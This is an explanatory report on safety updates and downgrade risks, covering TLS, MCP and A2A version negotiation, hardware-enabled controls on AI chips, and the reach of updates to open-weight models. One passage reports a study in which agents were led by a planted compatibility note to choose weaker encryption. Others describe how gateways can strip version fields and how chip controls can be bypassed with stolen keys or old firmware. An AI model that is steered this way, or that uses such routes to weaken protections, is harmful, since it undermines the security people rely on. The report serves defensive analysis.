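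4. The browser finds the marker, which shows that the server supports 1.3. Since the browser offered 1.3, someone must have interfered, and it ends the connection.

A server that supports nothing newer than TLS 1.2 doesn't add the marker, so the browser can distinguish an old server from an attack and still connect to it. The marker doesn't work with static RSA, an older way of exchanging keys in which the server doesn't sign the random number.

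Faulty equipment delayed TLS 1.3. A server that receives an unfamiliar version number should reply with the highest version it supports, but many servers rejected the connection instead. Some middleboxes, devices such as firewalls that sit between the browser and the server, also failed when they received a new number. A browser that switched on the new version would have lost connections that used to work. The designers solved this by making TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2. Eight years later, every TLS 1.3 connection still begins with the number for TLS 1.2 in the original version field and the real version in an extension that old equipment ignores.

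The marker can't protect a connection if one side supports only an old version. Removing that weakness requires withdrawing the old version. TLS 1.0 dates from 1999, but the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the standard, didn't deprecate versions 1.0 and 1.1 until 2021. Its revised TLS 1.3 standard of July 2026 forbids programs from negotiating them. The IETF can't force anyone to comply, so the standard also defines a marker for servers that use the forbidden versions anyway.

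### Downgrade protection in MCP and Agent2Agent

MCP connections over the internet normally run inside TLS, which prevents outsiders from changing the version in a request. However, many companies use a gateway that decrypts requests, inspects them and passes them on. A faulty or compromised gateway could replace a server's reply with a generic error. A client that supports both formats would then treat the server as old and switch to the old handshake. MCP has no equivalent of the TLS marker to correct this mistake.

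*Security Analysis of Bitcoin's V2 Transport Protocol* (2026) describes a similar weakness in Bitcoin's encrypted connections. If the other side disconnects immediately, the software is encouraged to retry with the old, unencrypted protocol, so an attacker can remove the encryption by interrupting the first attempt. An MCP developer who knows all the relevant servers are up to date can avoid this risk by removing the old versions from the client's list.

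Neither TLS nor a marker would help against a dishonest server. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026), an analysis of an early MCP version, found that servers declared their own capabilities and clients had no way to verify them. The July revision still relies on such declarations. Stronger evidence would require attestation, in which the server's hardware signs a statement about the software the server is running.

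Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets AI agents pass tasks to each other. Each agent publishes an "agent card", which lists its abilities, its addresses and the protocol version for each address. A client states its version in every request. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, a missing version means 0.3, not the latest. This rule keeps old clients working, but if a gateway drops the version from a 1.0 request, the agent will treat it as a 0.3 request. An old client that contacts an agent that supports only version 1.0 gets an error. The agent's operator can fix this by adding an address for version 0.3, but an operator who wants the new protections has to wait for the client's developer to update the client.

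A2A 1.0 also added two protections. According to Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, clients can verify a signature on the agent card, which would reveal tampering with the list of versions. An agent can also mark an extension as required. A2A's Go library, documented on pkg.go.dev, has a specific error for clients that try to use such an extension without declaring support for it.

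*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) rates four agent protocols and finds medium to high risks from updates and maintenance in all of them. It rates MCP as high-risk, partly because nothing stops an operator from reinstalling an old server with known vulnerabilities. The ratings are expert judgements based on the protocols' designs, and they predate MCP's July revision. But the revision doesn't solve the reinstallation problem, because a server can support the latest protocol version and still run outdated, vulnerable code.

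### When an old server lacks a consent feature

A hypothetical company has a new assistant that requires a consent extension. The extension requires the server to return a question for the user to answer before a tool moves money. The company's old accounting server doesn't support the extension. Each day the assistant sends that server 950 requests to look up invoices and 50 to pay them.

When a safety check is unavailable, a fail-open system continues and a fail-closed system stops. An AI assistant could also connect with reduced permissions and use only the tools that don't need consent.

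| Response | Requests completed per day | Payments made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | 1,000 | 50 |
| Fail-closed | 0 | 0 |
| Reduced permissions | 950 | 0 |

With the Python library's default settings, the assistant would switch to the old handshake and connect. Unless its developer had added a check for the consent extension, it would fail open.

Failing open is convenient because nothing stops working. But if one unconfirmed payment in 500 is wrong and each mistake costs £2,000, the missing check costs an average of £4 per payment, or £200 a day at 50 payments a day. An attacker could make the cost much higher, because making the server look old is enough to get the assistant to pay without asking.

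Failing closed prevents those payments but also blocks 950 harmless requests. Staff who can't look up an invoice may persuade the company to drop the consent requirement, which would leave it no safer than before.

Reduced permissions seem best here, and staff can make the 50 payments by hand. But the assistant can't rely on a tool's name or the server's description to know whether the tool is harmless, because a tool called "get invoice" might also mark the invoice as paid. Giving the assistant a read-only account would be safer, because the accounting system itself would then reject payments. The assistant could also ask for the user's consent itself before calling the payment tool. That works only if it knows everything the user needs to see, and the server may add a fee that the assistant doesn't know about.

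Failing open is sometimes better. Suppose a hospital assistant requires a new logging feature that an old server lacks. In an emergency, refusing to show a patient's allergies would probably do more harm than leaving a gap in the log.

### Agents that write their own protocols

In MCP and A2A, people write the protocol versions and programs choose between them. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposes Agora, in which AI agents write their own protocols. Two agents begin by exchanging messages in ordinary language. If they often need the same kind of message, they negotiate a protocol document, a plain-text description of the format and its meaning. Each agent can then write a short program that follows the document, so it no longer has to run a language model for every message.

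A hash of its text identifies each protocol document. An agent that receives an unfamiliar hash can download the document, check that its text matches the hash, and start using the protocol. No central body has to assign version numbers, and agents that have never interacted can reuse a protocol that others wrote.

Marro and colleagues ran two demonstrations. In one, an agent for a London tour company and a weather agent agreed on a format for forecasts. Negotiating and programming cost 4.3 cents, while an exchange in ordinary language cost 2 cents on average, so the new protocol paid for itself by the third request. In the other, 100 agents handled 1,000 tasks, such as booking hotel rooms and ordering food, for $7.67, compared with $36.23 when they used only ordinary language.

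These results show that agents can agree on a format and save money, but the demonstrations did not include an agent trying to cheat. Anbiaee and colleagues note that Agora's design assumes cooperative agents. They also warn that agents can accept outdated documents and that nobody has the authority to withdraw one. Agents can use a hash to confirm that they have the same text, but not to check whether the text is safe. If an early payment protocol left out the confirmation step, its hash would remain valid even after better versions followed.

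The Agent Network Protocol uses a similar process, described in *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). One agent states what it needs in ordinary language and suggests protocols. The other accepts, refuses or makes a counter-offer, and they continue until they agree or give up. Each agent then generates code for its side, and they test the code together on agreed data before using it. If their needs change, they start again. The joint test can reveal incompatibilities between the two programs, but compatible programs can still follow an unsafe procedure.

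The Agent Network Protocol also requires the user to approve high-risk actions, such as transferring money or disclosing private information. Each user has a separate cryptographic key for these actions, which the agent can use only after the user confirms the action, for example with a fingerprint or a password. This rule applies whatever protocol the agents negotiate. The white paper reports no experiments, so it provides no evidence about how well the negotiation or the confirmation rule works.

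### Conditional Safety Certificates

Machines can also negotiate over safety. An ordinary safety certificate covers a fixed system, but a machine may have to work with equipment that its makers have never seen. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) describes Conditional Safety Certificates, or ConSerts, which Schneider and Trapp introduced for this situation. A ConSert lists the safety guarantees that a component can give and the demands that other components must meet for each guarantee to hold.

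A hypothetical robot arm that works near people might have a certificate with three options:

- It can move at full speed if a camera guarantees to detect a person within 0.1 seconds.
- It can move slowly if the camera guarantees to detect a person within 0.5 seconds.
- Without either guarantee, it must stand still.

If the factory connects an old camera that guarantees detection within 0.3 seconds, the arm moves slowly. If a later update lets the camera guarantee 0.1 seconds, the arm can speed up without a new certificate of its own. When the machines connect, they can select only from the three predefined options. According to *WAP* (2021), safety experts or independent bodies issue the certificates during development, after checking the evidence for every guarantee by hand.

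*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) lists a practical experience report on using ConSerts on microcontrollers, local computers and cloud servers. But the method needs guarantees that experts can state precisely and support with evidence. They can do this for a camera's detection time but not for a language model's refusals, because nobody can guarantee how the model will respond to every wording of a request.

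### Should safety rules be negotiable?

One way to prevent downgrades is to remove negotiation. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) takes this approach in an encryption system for small businesses. Every client must use the same key-exchange method and cipher. The system contains no older alternative, so an attacker can't push two programs towards a weaker option. The system is also simpler to run because there are fewer settings to get wrong.

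This works well when one organisation controls both ends. It would be much harder for MCP, whose clients and servers belong to thousands of companies. Even in a closed system, someone may find a flaw in the only permitted method. The organisation would then have to update every program at once, or allow two methods for a while and accept the downgrade risk it had avoided. Without negotiation, each new safety rule would cut off every component that didn't yet support it, so companies might introduce fewer rules.

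Letting AI agents decide which protections they need has its own risk, because they can be persuaded to choose weaker ones. In *Nothing Breaks* (2026), agents configuring encryption read a document claiming that a newer method caused problems with older clients. The document looked like an ordinary compatibility note and contained no command to ignore security rules. In the main test, the agent chose the weaker setting in all 40 trials. The experiment did not test negotiation between two agents, but an agent in a negotiation would receive the same kind of argument from the other side.

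A sensible compromise is to let programs negotiate above a minimum that they can't change. Let *C* and *S* be the sets of versions that the client and server support, and let *m*_C and *m*_S be the lowest versions that their owners permit. The programs should use

*v* = max{*x* ∈ *C* ∩ *S* : *x* ≥ max(*m*_C, *m*_S)}

and refuse to connect if no such version exists. Suppose a client supports versions 1 to 3 and a server supports 1 and 2. If both owners permit version 1, the programs use version 2. If the client's owner then raises the minimum to 3, they can't connect until someone updates the server. Each owner can therefore enforce a safety update without waiting for everyone else, at the price of losing some connections. Ordinary code should enforce the minimum, so that a persuasive message can't lower it.

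Some safety features can't be ranked from weak to strong. Detailed logs help investigators but also store more private data, so a newer version with more logging may not be safer in every respect. For such features, an owner needs a list of requirements instead of a minimum version. The owners of the two programs may also both accept a rule that harms someone else. A user whose money the assistant spends has no part in the negotiation, which is a good reason to require her confirmation whatever the programs agree on.

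## Updatable hardware: changing safety functions in chips already sold

Someone who controls a computer can usually replace a program that enforces a minimum version with an older copy that doesn't. Chips can prevent this for their own firmware by storing the minimum version in circuits that nobody can reset. Several researchers want to use these circuits to enforce rules about AI, such as who may use the most powerful chips, and to let an agreed authority change the rules after the chips leave the factory.

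### How a chip checks new firmware

A modern AI chip protects its firmware in four steps:

1. The maker computes a hash of the new firmware and signs it with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them.
2. When the chip powers on, it runs a small program that the maker fixed at manufacture. This program verifies the signature and starts the firmware only if the signature is valid. Engineers call this secure boot.
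3. Old firmware also has a valid signature, even if it has a known vulnerability. The chip therefore compares the version number with a stored minimum and rejects anything lower. This is anti-rollback protection. The minimum can only rise, often because each increase permanently burns a microscopic fuse.
4. The chip measures the firmware it is running, usually by hashing it, and signs the result with a private key of its own. A remote server checks the signature and compares the measurement with the values it expects. This is attestation.

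NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, offers attestation through a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. According to NVIDIA, a program on the customer's server collects signed measurements from each chip and sends them to NVIDIA, which compares them with reference values it produced when building the firmware. The service returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. Attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the widely used H100.

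*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) points out a gap in anti-rollback protection. Suppose version 5 has a vulnerability and version 6 fixes it. A chip whose owner never installed version 6 may still have a stored minimum version of 4, so the owner can load version 5 and exploit it at any time. The hole closes only when the owner installs the fix and the stored minimum rises. Petrie therefore wants the attestation to include the minimum as well as the current version.

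### Why the old version has to come back as version 9

A chip maker can't always undo a faulty update by restoring the old version, as a model provider can. If *v* is the version of the new firmware and *m* is the stored minimum, the chip accepts the firmware only if the signature is valid and

*v* ≥ *m*

Suppose a data centre's chips run version 7, which has a security vulnerability. The maker releases version 8, which fixes the vulnerability and raises *m* to 8. A week later, the data centre's owner finds that version 8 crashes under heavy load and tries to reinstall version 7. Its signature is still valid, but the chips reject it because 7 is less than 8.

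The maker can relabel the version 7 code as version 9, sign it and release it. The chips accept it because 9 is greater than 8. But this also brings back the vulnerability, and the version check no longer blocks the vulnerable code. A better version 9 would add only the security fix to the old code, but the maker would need time to write and test it, and the chips would keep crashing in the meantime.

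The maker could instead release version 8 but leave *m* at 7 for two weeks. Owners could then return to version 7 if something went wrong, but an attacker who controlled a machine could do the same. How long to wait depends on whether the maker worries more about a faulty update or an attack. If version 8 stops the chip from starting, releasing version 9 won't help unless the chip has a separate way to load it, such as a protected recovery program.

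Fuses also run out. A chip with 64 fuses for this purpose could raise its minimum once a month for five years and four months. Manufacturers can make the fuses last longer by raising the minimum only when a release fixes a vulnerability.

### Offline licensing

Secure boot makes it hard to remove a rule the maker has put in the firmware. Petrie proposes using this to enforce US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The new firmware would stop a chip from working without a current licence from a regulator. Smuggled and stolen chips would soon become useless, and the regulator could also withhold licences if someone discovered that a new kind of AI model was dangerous.

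Each licence is a small signed file that contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip handles it as follows:

1. At start-up, the chip looks for a licence with its own identity number, a valid signature from the regulator, and a licence number higher than any it has used before.
2. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no computing.
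3. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use in just under a week. The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can deliver the licence file by any route.

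The design requires secure boot, anti-rollback protection and some memory that an attacker can't rewrite. NVIDIA's product description for the H100 lists the first two, and anti-rollback protection needs such memory, so Petrie infers that the chip has all three. But the description doesn't specify how much of that memory is free. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits. If it has 100 and each licence uses one, a chip with a five-year life can accept a new licence only every 18 days on average. If the chip has too little free memory, it could generate a random number at each start-up and wait for the regulator to sign it.

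Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a robust version in six. Persuading owners to install it would be harder. A chip already sold will keep working on its old firmware, so its owner gains nothing from an update that can switch it off. Petrie suggests a legal requirement, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These could work on a large cloud company, but not on smugglers, who have no warranty and don't apply for approval. The method would therefore cover new chips, which leave the factory with the firmware installed, much better than chips that smugglers already have.

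### How long an old rule stays in force

Licences can also enforce updates. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that each licence specify a minimum firmware version. When the authority adopts a new rule, it raises the minimum. An owner who ignores the update can keep using the chip until the current licence expires, and then has to install the new firmware or stop using it.

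If a licence lasts for a period *L*, the old rule can therefore remain in force for up to *L* after the change, and for *L*/2 on average if the chips' renewal dates are evenly spread. An owner who has saved *k* unused licences, each with the old minimum, can keep using the old rule for up to (*k* + 1)*L*. With three-month licences and two saved, that is nine months. The table assumes that no owner has saved any licences.

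| Renewal period | Longest delay | Average delay | Licences per year for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 36.5 million |
| 1 week | 1 week | 3.5 days | 5.2 million |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 1.2 million |
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 0.4 million |

Short licences put new rules into force quickly, but they make the chips depend on the authority's computers. If those computers failed for two days and owners renewed only at the last moment, every chip with a one-day licence would stop, compared with about 2% of chips with 90-day licences.

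A licence that counts clock cycles gives a less certain deadline than one that counts days, because an idle chip doesn't use up its allowance. An owner could save cycles until after the authority stops issuing licences. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring reports of each chip's usage, and Petrie's earlier paper suggests making owners prove they have used their old licences before they get new ones.

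### Off-switches built into future chips

A firmware licence check is a single mechanism, so an attacker with the right equipment has to defeat only one thing per chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of separate checks into the circuits. Each check, or "security block", controls some small but essential function, such as directing data to the correct part of the chip. A block works in this way:

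1. Its allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number.
4. The block verifies the signature, adds to its allowance and lets the function run until the allowance is used up.

Each random number is new, so an old licence is useless. The chip stops by default because the authority cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip, which may be shielded and disconnected from the internet. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions next to them. Petrie estimates that one block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion.

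The extra strength makes the mechanism harder to update. The maker wires the authority's public key into the circuits, so no one, including the maker, can replace it. A thief who copies the authority's private key can issue unlimited licences, and no firmware update can stop this. If the authority loses every copy of the private key, the chips stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in different places, requiring several key holders to act together, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft wouldn't unlock them all.

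The number of licences is also a problem. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day. That is two billion licences to sign each day, or about 23,000 a second, so computers would have to issue them automatically. People could decide which owners to approve, but they couldn't examine individual licences.

### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

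An off-switch controls only whether a chip runs. Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or flexHEGs, would also control what the chip computes. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the proposal, which has two main parts. A guarantee processor would monitor the AI chip's work and check it against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure around both would reveal tampering or disable the chip in response.

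One of Petrie and Aarne's examples is a limit on how much computation may go into a single model. Each guarantee processor keeps a log of the operations its chip has performed and attaches the log to any data it sends to other chips. A receiving chip adds the new entries to its own log, keeping a separate figure for each source so that it doesn't count the same work twice. If the rule stops a training run at 10²⁶ operations, a developer might try to continue by saving the half-trained model and loading it as if it were fresh data. But if the rule also delays outside data by three months, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take ten runs and at least 30 months.

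A limit like that may soon be too high or too low, so the processor has to accept new rules. The process resembles a firmware update with several signers instead of one:

1. During manufacture, the processor receives a list of *n* authorised signers with their public keys.
2. The signers review a proposed rule and sign its hash if they agree.
3. The processor ignores signatures from anyone not on the list and counts each signer only once.
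4. It installs the rule if it finds at least *k* valid signatures.

The number *k* can depend on the type of update. Changing the limit from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ might need a simple majority, while replacing the whole system might need a larger one. An update can also change the list of signers or the value of *k*.

If the system only has to prove which rules a chip follows, owners can install updates whenever they like, because the attestation identifies the rules in force. If everyone has to follow the new rule, Petrie and Aarne would add the expiring licences described above.

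Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider who should sign new rules if countries used the system to enforce a treaty. In their basic version, a small group of major states must all sign any new rule. Each rule expires after a set period, such as three months, and a chip without a current rule locks. If the states can't agree on a replacement, a majority of them can extend the old rule, which prevents a single state from locking the chips by refusing to sign.

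Unanimity protects each state from the others, but it also lets the state least worried about a risk block any rule against it. Expiry creates a smaller problem by letting states update at different times. Anti-rollback protection stops a state from returning to the old rule after installing the new one, so a state that waits until everyone else has updated will be the only one still able to do what the new rule forbids. With three-month lifetimes, that advantage could last up to three months.

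### What needs new silicon

All three proposals depend on the hardware already in place. The table shows which features a maker could add to existing chips and which require new or additional parts.

| Function | Firmware on existing chips | New or added hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Licence check | One check, if the chip has secure boot, anti-rollback protection and protected memory | Thousands of independent checks |
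| Proof of firmware version | Yes, if the chip has its own signing key | A key for chips that lack one |
| Rules about the work itself | Simple rules, within the limits of existing components | A guarantee processor with access to the data |
| Protection from tampering | Only what the chip already has | A sealed enclosure |

Some additional parts can be installed without waiting for a new chip. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising short-term option for flexHEGs is to replace or modify the network card, which handles the data passing between chips. A data centre could fit a new card to its existing machines, but an attacker could detach the card more easily than a circuit inside the chip.

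Building a guarantee processor into the chip would be more secure but would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all the leading designs. The older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if manufacturers had started when the paper came out in April 2025, the new chips would not displace the old ones before about 2029.

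Makers can't fix some flaws in chips they have already sold. If the fault is in the fixed program that performs the first signature check, new firmware loads too late to correct it. Firmware also can't change a key wired into the circuits or add fuses to a chip that has used them all. Physical tampering may defeat a check even if it has no software faults. Until the owner replaces the chips, restricting access to the machines reduces the risk, and companies that rely on attestation can stop trusting reports from the affected chip model.

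### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are closer to practical use than any of the three designs. The usual method measures how quickly a chip answers. A server at a known location sends a random number, and the chip signs it and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the distance *d* between them satisfies

*d* ≤ *ct*/2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. If a server in Singapore receives a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A reply after 30 milliseconds allows any distance up to 4,500 kilometres, so the chip could be in China, or it could be next door on a slow network. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away. It also relies on the signing key staying inside the chip, because anyone with a copy of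 the key could answer from Singapore on behalf of a chip elsewhere.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from communication delays and other data from the server, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In late November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) to use the tool, which covered more than 100,000 chips at the time. NVIDIA will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

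The tool can report a missing chip but can't disable it, because the program on the customer's server only reads data. A customer who wants to hide a chip can remove the program. NVIDIA then has a reason to investigate because the reports have stopped, but it doesn't know where the chip is. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says NVIDIA has not announced a penalty for customers who don't comply. The lack of attestation on Hopper chips also makes it harder to confirm that a report comes from the chip it names.

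Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, go further by proposing firmware that disables or limits a chip if it enters an unauthorised area. They aim to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, though they don't expect perfect security and would keep ordinary export controls.

### The US Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported chips, but not automatic shutdown. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and an August draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) required each exported chip to have a mechanism for verifying its location. The US semiconductor industry's trade association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA belongs to the association, but its representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who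 supports the bill, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

By then, the bill had become more flexible. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga (2026) offered in June, requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. This could be a location check by firmware or software, regular inspections, or a signed statement from a trustworthy US company that all its chips are accounted for. The Commerce Department would have a year from the Act's passage to issue the final rules, and could waive them if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness.

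The Act applies only to data-centre chips outside the United States. It doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, a geographical lock or any physical change to the hardware for location checks, but it doesn't ban them either. Two years after passage, the department must consider stronger mechanisms, including ones that prevent unauthorised use, and may require those it finds appropriate.

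The requirements apply when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip that stays in the same overseas data centre would not need a new mechanism. The department could still check that chip's location and owner, but the Act would mostly change chips sold from now on.

Support grew in November 2026, when the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based NVIDIA customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lawmakers from both parties then pushed to attach several chip bills to the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 3 December, the last committee chair whose approval they needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Bloomberg). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half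 a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it had not by 4 December.

### Who should control the updates?

Whoever can tighten the rules on a chip can also use that power for other purposes. A manufacturer could let licences lapse to force customers to buy new chips. A government could cut off another country's data centres during a trade dispute. A thief could use a stolen signing key to unlock smuggled chips, or a stolen firmware key to install malicious firmware.

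NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a 2025 statement, opposes all built-in controls that could disable a chip without its owner's consent. The company says that hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars all use its processors. According to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025), NVIDIA cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip promoted by the US National Security Agency in the 1990s that let the government read users' messages. NVIDIA argues that others will eventually use a weakness built in for one party. The company also had a commercial reason to object. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators had just summoned its executives over suspected tracking features in the H20, a chip it sold in China.

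The danger is real, but NVIDIA already has part of the power it warns about. It signs the firmware for its own chips, so a thief with its signing key could already make malicious firmware look genuine. For now, owners can decline an update and keep using the chip. Expiring licences would remove that choice, and the authority could shut down a chip by not renewing its licence. That is a much greater power than signing optional updates, and supporters of licensing have three main proposals for limiting it.

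#### Several signers

Requiring several signatures makes theft and abuse harder, but it also makes it easier to block an update. Suppose each signer has a 5% chance of losing its key to a thief in a given year and, separately, a 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign an urgent update. If *k* of *n* signatures are necessary and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets enough keys is

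P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* signers from *n*.

| Signatures required | Thief can sign | Urgent update blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The only signer | 5% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Requiring three of five signatures is much better than relying on a single signer on both counts, but the figures depend on the signers being independent. If all five keep their keys in the same type of device, one flaw could expose every key. If three are close allies, they may act together, and with a fixed threshold of three, they could sign an update that removes the other two from the list. A change to the list should therefore need more signatures than an ordinary rule.

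Aarne and Petrie suggest different thresholds for different actions. A new rule might need every state's signature, while a licence to keep a chip running might need only one. A government that wanted to disable a rival's chips would then have to persuade all the others to withhold their licences too. However, a thief who stole any one state's key could keep smuggled chips running (a 22.6% chance in the table). Any choice of *k* that better protects legitimate owners from a shutdown also makes the system less effective against smugglers.

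#### Open designs

Publishing the design would let outsiders search for hidden controls. Aarne and Petrie mention OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for the security components of chips, as possible starting points. But experts can miss a deliberate weakness even in a public document. Many people suspect that the National Security Agency planted one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a published US standard for generating random numbers. To address this, Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries design the system together and justify every choice to each other.

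Even if a chip's design is perfect, the factory may not have followed it. Inspectors can check by taking apart a random sample of chips and comparing their circuits with the design. If someone has altered 1% of the chips, a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including an altered one. But inspectors will almost certainly miss a change made only to the ten chips going to a particular laboratory.

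Two countries that don't trust each other's factories could each supply a guarantee processor and require the two to agree, so that neither country could secretly loosen the rules. But Aarne and Petrie's version locks the chip when the processors disagree, so a country that hid a fault in its own processor could use it to shut down the other's chips.

#### Limits on what an update may change

A chip could have some basic functions that no update can remove. For example, it might always be able to run at reduced speed, or in small groups, regardless of what the signers decide. A hospital scanner would then keep working through a political dispute or a failure of the licensing system. This seems the most useful protection for ordinary owners, because it doesn't depend on the signers behaving well.

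It also has the clearest drawback. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that nobody can patch a vulnerability in the permanent rules without the owner's cooperation. The right minimum is also hard to choose. A generous one could let a determined group train a dangerous model within it, especially as training methods improve, while a very low one would protect hardly anyone. Aarne and Petrie add that ruling out whole classes of abusive rules in advance may not be technically feasible.

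#### Verification without an off-switch

Much of the dispute disappears if the chips only report which rules they follow. The owner can refuse to install an update or to send a report, and the other parties can respond by inspecting the site or refusing to sell more chips. This design doesn't give anyone a new way to turn off computers, such as those in a hospital. The Chip Security Act takes roughly this approach to location.

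Reporting alone can't stop someone who is willing to be caught. A state could openly leave an agreement and use all its chips the same day. Aarne and Petrie still think that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on locks. If a state secretly found a way to unlock its own chips, the other states might need a long time to unlock theirs, and the cheater could build a lead. Without locks, the other states could respond as soon as they noticed.

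## Reach: copies and devices that an update cannot get to

In the designs for updatable chips, a chip that does not receive the new rule is meant to stop working eventually. Most AI systems have no such mechanism, and their old versions keep running. The value of a safety update therefore depends on its reach, the share of deployed copies that it can change.

An update reaches a copy only if the device can receive it (connection), the owner lets it install (consent) and the device has enough memory and processing power to run it (hardware capacity). Let *c* be the share of devices that are online, *a* the share of online devices whose owners accept the update, and *h* the share of those that can run it. Then

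reach = *c* × *a* × *h*

Suppose a company has sold a million home assistants and releases a safer model for them. If 90% of the devices are online, the update can reach 900,000. If the owners of 80% of those accept it, and 70% of the remaining 720,000 devices can run the new model, the company updates 504,000, or about half of those it sold. Even if every online owner accepted, the company would update only 63%, because 30% of the online devices still couldn't run the new model.

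The formula uses shares of successively smaller groups. If a company instead measures each share across all its devices, it can't multiply them unless the three problems are unrelated. If 10% of all devices are offline, 20% have unwilling owners and 30% are too weak, reach could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. It would be 40% if no device had more than one problem, and 70% if all the devices that are offline or have unwilling owners were among the 30% that are too weak.

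The benefit of updating only half of the devices depends on the kind of harm. If the old model gives bad medical advice equally often on every device, updating half of them prevents about half of the bad advice. But if the old model helps people build weapons, someone who wants that help needs only one old copy and can search for one.

### Downloaded weights

Misuse of old copies is hardest to prevent with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer that finds a weakness can publish a safer version and delete the old file from its own page, but anyone with a copy can upload it again. Downloaded copies don't update automatically, so the safer version reaches only the people who choose to install it.

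Customers who use an open model through a host are easier to reach, because the host can replace the model for them, as Together AI did with an old Mistral model. But a customer who objects to the replacement can download the old weights and run them elsewhere.

Most downloads may happen before a developer has time to find and fix a problem. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025), which uses data from the main website for sharing open models, shows downloads of several DeepSeek models rising steeply after release and then levelling off. Other models' download curves varied too much for the paper's formula to fit them well, so the pattern isn't general. The paper also counts the fine-tuned models made from each release. These can inherit a weakness from the original, and replacing the original doesn't change them.

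Download counts don't measure how long people keep using a model. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays at or above half its peak. This definition is sensible for comparing popular models with obscure ones, but it doesn't show when people have stopped using an old version. A model with 100,000 users at its peak would reach the end of its lifespan with almost 50,000 people still using it. Neither measure includes copies that people run privately, which leave no public record.

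Since developers can't withdraw released weights, some researchers try to build in safeguards that will last. Ordinary refusal training doesn't last, because anyone with the weights can train the model to comply. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters dangerous material out of the text from which the model first learns, since fine-tuning away a model's refusals can't expose knowledge it never acquired. The filtered models appeared to resist more hostile fine-tuning than earlier papers had tried in similar tests on biology. The paper calls the comparison rough, because those studies used different models, data and training settings.

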